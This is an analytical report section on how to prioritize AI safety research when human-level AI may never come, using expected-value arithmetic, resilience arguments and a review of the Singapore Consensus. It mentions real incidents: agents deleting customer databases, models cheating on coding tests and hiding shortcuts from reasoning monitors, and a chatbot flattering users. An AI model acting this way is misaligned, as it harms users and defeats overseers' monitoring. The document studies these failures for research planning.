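Almost none of these people say that human-level AI is impossible, so the doubt that research planners meet in practice is nearly always that it will arrive later than expected. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues made one of the rare arguments that it will never arrive, at least by current means. They argued that learning human-level cognition from data would take an unmanageable amount of computation. However, their proof allows for almost any pattern of human behaviour, and real behaviour may have enough structure to make the problem easier.

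Research priorities depend on whether human-level AI will never arrive or is only distant. If it will never arrive, research that helps only with such AI is worthless except as theory. If it will arrive in thirty years, the research still has value, but some of it will be out of date by then. Suppose someone is 90% sure of that date, and a safety method built for today's models loses half its usefulness every decade. A method that would be worth 100 if human-level AI came tomorrow is then worth 0.9 × 100 × ⅛, or about 11. That is the same expected value it would have if there were an 11% chance of human-level AI tomorrow.

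The AI Futures Project objects to the idea that preparation can wait because a problem is far off. It points to climate change, antibiotic resistance and housing shortages, where people now wish that earlier generations had started sooner. The examples are fair, but they support some kinds of preparation more than others. It makes sense to start early on expertise, laws and institutions, which take decades to build and go out of date slowly, but a technique for inspecting one type of model can wait until the type that matters exists.

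Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*.

### A simple model of what research is worth

Let p be the chance that human-level AI arrives. If a line of research is worth A when it does and B when it doesn't, its expected value is

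pA + (1 − p)B.

The values in this example are invented, and p is the probability that human-level AI arrives. Research on preventing an AI takeover is worth 100 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't. Research on limiting agents' permissions is worth 40 if it arrives, because it would help contain a human-level system, and 30 if it doesn't, because it still prevents agents from deleting databases. The expected value of takeover research is then 100p, while that of permissions research is 40p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 10p. Permissions research is therefore worth more whenever p is below one third.

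For a doubter, the result still depends on the stakes. If preventing a takeover is worth 10,000 instead of 100, the two are equal when 9,990p = 30, and the threshold falls to about 0.3%.

| Chance of human-level AI | Limiting permissions | Preventing takeover, if A = 100 | Preventing takeover, if A = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 35 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 31 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 30.1 | 1 | 100 |
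| 0.1% | 30.01 | 0.1 | 10 |

Research priorities depend on what is at stake as well as on how likely human-level AI is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% would choose permissions research under one estimate of the stakes and takeover research under another.

A is the value of the research, not the size of the catastrophe. If the loss from a takeover would be 1,000,000 and the research makes a takeover one percentage point less likely, A is 10,000. If the reduction is only one hundredth of a percentage point, A is 100, and the threshold goes back up to a third. People who multiply a small probability by an enormous loss often leave out how much the research would reduce that probability, which can matter as much as p.

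The higher stakes also raise the value of permissions research, because an agent that cannot reach money or servers is harder to misuse and easier to stop. If permissions research is 40% as useful against a takeover as research aimed directly at preventing one, its A rises to 4,000 and the threshold moves only from 0.3% to 0.5%.

The expected value above, V, is for a whole line of research, but a funder wants to know what one more researcher would add. That also depends on how tractable the problem is and how many people already work on it. Suppose that each newcomer adds Vt/n, where t is tractability and n is the number of people in the field. At p = 10% and the original stakes, V is 10 for takeover research and 31 for permissions research. If 100 people work on takeover, 1,000 work on permissions and t = 1 for both, a newcomer adds 0.1 to takeover research and 0.031 to permissions research.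 The newcomer adds more to takeover research, despite its lower V, because fewer people work on it. If permissions research is five times as tractable, a newcomer adds 0.155 to it, which is more than they would add to takeover research.

Learning more about p, the probability of human-level AI, can also be valuable. At p = 30% and the original stakes, the best choice is permissions research, which is worth 33. Someone who knew in advance whether human-level AI would arrive would choose takeover research in the 30% of cases where it does and permissions research in the rest, for an average of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51. Advance knowledge would therefore be worth 18, more than half the value of the permissions research. This gives people who doubt that human-level AI will arrive a good reason to fund tests of their forecast. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials of whether agents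 can do open-ended research, partly to get early warning if AI starts to improve itself.

### Whether a small chance should dominate

Those who would prioritize even a small chance of catastrophe argue mainly that it would be irreversible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, explain that people cannot learn from an existential catastrophe and put better safeguards in place afterwards, which leads some researchers to prioritize unlikely but extreme outcomes. By contrast, engineers were able to fix AWS's race condition after the failure.

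Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation itself. In passages that the AI Futures Project quotes, they argue that a meaningful probability needs either a record of similar events, as with car accidents, or a precise model, such as the rules of poker, and that AI catastrophe has neither. They argue that forecasters' estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude, so a government should not restrict people's freedom based on them.

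The AI Futures Project replies that this argument would also rule out preparing for nuclear war. A quarter of forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The Project also compares the argument with early 2020, when some commentators thought a Covid pandemic was too speculative to prepare for because no one had yet shown that the virus could spread everywhere. It argues that being very uncertain whether something is dangerous doesn't justify acting as if it were safe.

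Even without a better estimate of p, a funder has to divide the money somehow, and so acts as if p were above or below some threshold. The AI Futures Project seems right about that. But a range of 16% to 40% is narrow. If estimates of p run from 0.1% to 50%, and A is just as uncertain, the formula can support almost any budget. It is more useful for showing what someone must believe to justify a given budget. With the values above, a person who spends everything on takeover research must believe that human-level AI has at least a 0.3% chance of arriving and that the research would help. Many doubters would accept that chance but deny that the research would help.

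### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when a company develops it, so society has many chances to intervene between development and harm. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes alignment, and they call resilience the most neglected of them.

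*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, makes the policy case for resilience, which means spreading defences across society. For example, governments can guard against a biological attack by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. The main alternative is to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can control enriched uranium because it is hard to make. But the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals match the leading models within months, so restrictions delay the spread of dangerous models only briefly and fail all at once if somebody finds a cheaper way to train one.

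Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is software that finds flaws in other software. For years, automated tools have done this on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Defenders may also find flaws faster than they can safely fix them, since rushed patches may have caused some of the bank outages in November.

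They also explain why governments have done so little about it. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting an AI company takes one order from the executive, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the company that created the risk.

Resilience appeals to people who doubt that human-level AI will arrive because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely that is. Its weakness is that it assumes the defenders' tools will serve the defenders. The AI Futures Project argues that if the AI systems on both sides had aims of their own, neither side would have a defence. Such systems would have to be far more advanced than those in any of the six cases, so the objection has little force unless AI keeps advancing.

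The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies, since both sides want transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. According to *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), both sides also expect that, before any strong form of AGI appears, AI will keep failing at some routine tasks and will remain unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability through at least 2029.

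This agreement supports people who favour work that is useful whether or not human-level AI arrives. Such work is a sensible default, but it can also become a way to avoid a decision. Measures that everyone supports may already be well funded and may do little about the hardest problems in either future. Incident reporting, for instance, would not help much against a system that hides what it does.

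### Harm that accumulates

In the model, catastrophe happens only with human-level AI, but some researchers dispute that. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed. For example, a cyberattack on a power grid would do more damage in a country where operators have forgotten how to run the grid by hand and fake announcements are so common that nobody believes official ones. Grey and Segerie point out that risks of this kind don't require any single AI system to behave badly.

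In the model, this makes B large. If takeover research has A = 10,000 and research on accumulating harm is worth 1,000 whether or not human-level AI arrives, takeover research is worth more only if p is above 10%. The threshold was 0.3% when the alternative was permissions research. Someone who accepts Kasirzadeh's argument can therefore give priority to problems that don't require human-level AI without taking catastrophe any less seriously.

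Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about what they call gradual disempowerment. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent. If AI took over those roles, institutions could gradually stop serving people without anyone seizing power. But this scenario requires AI good enough to replace people in most jobs, which is close to human-level AI as defined here, so it does not clearly pass the independence test. Milder versions might, because an army or a tax office could come to depend on AI that can't do everything.

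There is little evidence for accumulating harm. The experiments on covert persuasion and social media feeds count against rapid erosion, but neither lasted long enough to detect a change that takes ten years. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists dependence on AI among the risks that could do significant harm without dramatic gains in capability, but this is based on judgment rather than measurement. The most useful research here would be slow and routine, such as testing every year how well grid operators can work without their software.

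### Which lines gain and which lose

The formula also shows which research becomes more valuable as p falls. Rewritten, it is

B + p(A − B),

so a lower p raises the value of research with B above A and reduces the value of research with A above B. B can exceed A when human-level AI would solve the problem by itself.

| Line of research | Effect of a lower p | Reason, from the cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
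| Coping with unfamiliar conditions | Gains | Waymo's cars entered lane closures that a person would have understood, and will need engineered fixes if they never acquire that judgment |
| Choosing and auditing targets | Holds | A perfect forecaster of hospital bills would still have passed over sicker patients |
| Loosening shared dependencies | Holds | The AWS outage involved no AI |
| Protecting chatbot users | Holds | GPT-4o needed only fluent language to flatter people |
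| Limiting permissions and keeping backups | Loses a little, but rises in rank | Weak and strong agents both deleted data when they had access to it |
| Catching agents that cheat | Loses some if AI stalls, holds if it improves unevenly | Current models already cheat, and coding is one of the easiest skills to train |
| Preventing long-term deception and takeover | Loses most | No documented system has carried out the whole sequence |

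If human-level AI is unlikely, research on preventing AI takeover becomes less valuable, so research on the problems in this report should move up in priority. The value of most of this research stays the same, because problems such as giving a system the wrong objective exist at every level of ability.

Some takeover research would still be useful, though. Monitoring models' written reasoning was meant to reveal dangerous plans, but it also catches agents that special-case a test. It can fail for either purpose, since Google accidentally applied a penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Research that applies only to systems far beyond today's, such as proofs about how a superintelligence would reason, would lose the most value.

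Research priorities also depend on how one expects AI to fall short of human level. Research on misuse keeps most of its value if AI's hacking and biology skills keep improving, but research on security flaws becomes less urgent if AI stalls. The Government Office for Science describes two futures in which progress slows and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In one, few organisations adopt AI and security measures contain most of the harm. In the other, capable models are freely available, many more people use them, and security measures are less effective. AI is equally capable in both futures, so anyone who expects a slowdown still has to consider how widely people will use the AI available.

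Some research priorities should change because of the evidence, however likely one thinks human-level AI is. The persuasion experiments suggest that researchers should worry less about chatbots secretly shifting a nation's politics and more about the few distressed users who talk to them for hours. The replications of agent incidents suggest putting less effort into wording rules better and more into separate credentials.

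### Whether companies will fix everyday failures anyway

Companies lose customers when their products fail, so an economist might argue that they will fix all these faults without outside research. Charitable or public money would then be better spent on takeover research, even for someone who doubts that human-level AI is likely, because nobody has a commercial reason to do it. This argument works when the company that can fix a fault also loses money from it, which varies a good deal across the six cases.

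| Case | Who bore most of the cost | What prompted a response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital algorithm | Patients it passed over, who could not have known | A study by outside researchers |
| Cheating on tests | Anyone relying on the code | Tests by developers and outside evaluators |
| Deleted databases | The customer and the customer's own clients | Public complaints from customers |
| ChatGPT's flattery | Users, many of whom had liked it in trials | Complaints from other users |
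| AWS outage | Businesses that rely on AWS, and their customers | The outage itself |
| Waymo's cars | Other road users and road workers | The failures, then pressure from regulators |

The objection fits databases and cloud services well. Replit, Railway and AWS all changed their systems after the failures, and each had paying customers who knew exactly what had gone wrong and could leave.

Commercial pressure is a poor way to fix the hospital algorithm, because the developer's customers were hospitals, not the patients who lost out. It can even make flattery worse, because flattery pleases the customer.

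Suppose a fault does $10 million of harm and costs $1 million to fix. Society gains from fixing it, but if the company bears only 5% of the harm, it would spend $1 million to save $500,000, so it has no financial reason to act. If liability or lost customers raised its share above 10%, it would have a financial reason to fix the fault, even without new research.

Even a company with a strong incentive to fix its own product has little reason to help its competitors. Replit's changes did not protect PocketOS nine months later. A shared collection of tests, like the one Wang and colleagues built from incident reports, benefits every developer without earning any of them money. Public or charitable funding is most useful for this kind of shared work and for work on harms that victims cannot see.

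Marcus takes a harder line. In an interview on 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he argued that companies regulating themselves was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). Grey and Segerie likewise count corporate indifference, meaning a company's acceptance of known risks when profits are at stake, among the factors that worsen every other risk. The cases of flattery and the hospital algorithm support them more than the case of deleted data does.

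The economist's argument also applies to takeover research. A takeover would ruin the company that caused it, so that company has some reason to prevent one. But it would bear only a tiny share of the total loss, while keeping the profits it earned by getting ahead of its rivals. Market incentives to prevent both takeover and hidden everyday harms are therefore weak, and they don't by themselves favour research on one over the other.

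### How this compares with the Singapore Consensus

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), published in July 2026, is the closest thing the field has to an agreed agenda. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included people from leading AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. The 2025 edition had three parts, on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after deployment. The new edition adds a fourth, on societal resilience, because the growth in incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

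That is a clear move towards Narayanan and Kapoor, and much of the agenda would suit someone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive.

| Area | What the Consensus recommends | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | Better measures of sycophancy, and gradual release with real-world trials, as for new medicines | ChatGPT's flattery |
| Agents in the economy | Confining agents so that mistakes stay contained, and tests that match real-world reliability | Deleted databases |
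| Cyber misuse | Tools that favour defenders and faster patching, including for critical infrastructure | The bank outages |
| Loss of control | Tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested | The takeover scenario |

The first of ten principles for managing agents in a companion report is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Following it would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Clinical-style trials for chatbots seem especially valuable, because following users for months could measure harm that a thumbs-up rating does not show.

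Loss of control stays on the agenda. Someone who doubts that AI will reach human level might object, but the Consensus gives reasons that don't depend entirely on human-level AI. Developers already use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to check the oversight itself. Vaid's AI reviewer had a similar problem, since it caught nearly all the cheats but didn't stop them from spreading. Research on how to check AI overseers would be useful even if models never improved.

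The agenda also has gaps for someone who thinks human-level AI is unlikely. It concerns general-purpose AI, so the hospital's scoring formula and Waymo's cars fall mostly outside it. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly narrowed its scope this year. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy and environmental effects, while the 2026 edition focuses on risks from the most capable AI and leaves broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations panel. This may be a sensible division of labour, but anyone who doubts that AI will reach human level should check that the other bodies are doing the work.

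Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also write in the Consensus that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability. They describe the science on image-based abuse as fairly mature and blame slow adoption. The deleted databases fit this pattern, since the rule about limiting access is half a century old. For problems of this kind, studying why companies don't use a known safeguard may be worth more than developing a new one.

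### Where the effort goes now

It is hard to establish whether everyday harms are neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more funding for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project says this description of the research is false. It says that papers at major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It adds that, as far as it can tell, Microsoft alone employs more researchers on bias, privacy and fairness than all companies together employ on alignment and existential risk.

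Both could be right, because they are counting different things. AI safety research deals mostly with capable future systems if it is defined narrowly, but most of it does not if the definition includes fairness research. The ten-to-one figure dates from 2025 and comes from a party to the dispute.

Someone who doubts that human-level AI will arrive could fund work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in either AI ethics or AI safety, since both fields study these topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's analysis of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers found that ethics papers have long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers mostly try to anticipate risks from greater capability. Their collection is not enough to decide which field a doubter should prioritize. The two counts are nearly equal because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered the papers. The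 ethics papers come from two specialist conferences, while the safety papers include reports from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. A paper may take a student a month or a company's team a year, and much of the work on preventing outages never becomes a paper. Counting the money or staff devoted to each type of harm would be a far better way to judge how neglected each one is.

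Broad labels can mislead funders. A large literature on fairness does not mean that anyone is studying how AI agents misuse stray credentials, or how many driverless cars a blackout would stop at once. Funders would do better to ask who is working on each specific failure and whether those researchers have the data they need. For several of the cases here, companies hold basic figures that outsiders lack, such as how users of different ChatGPT versions fared or how many lane closures Waymo's cars handled correctly. Getting those figures released might cost less than a new research programme and would be useful however likely human-level AI is.
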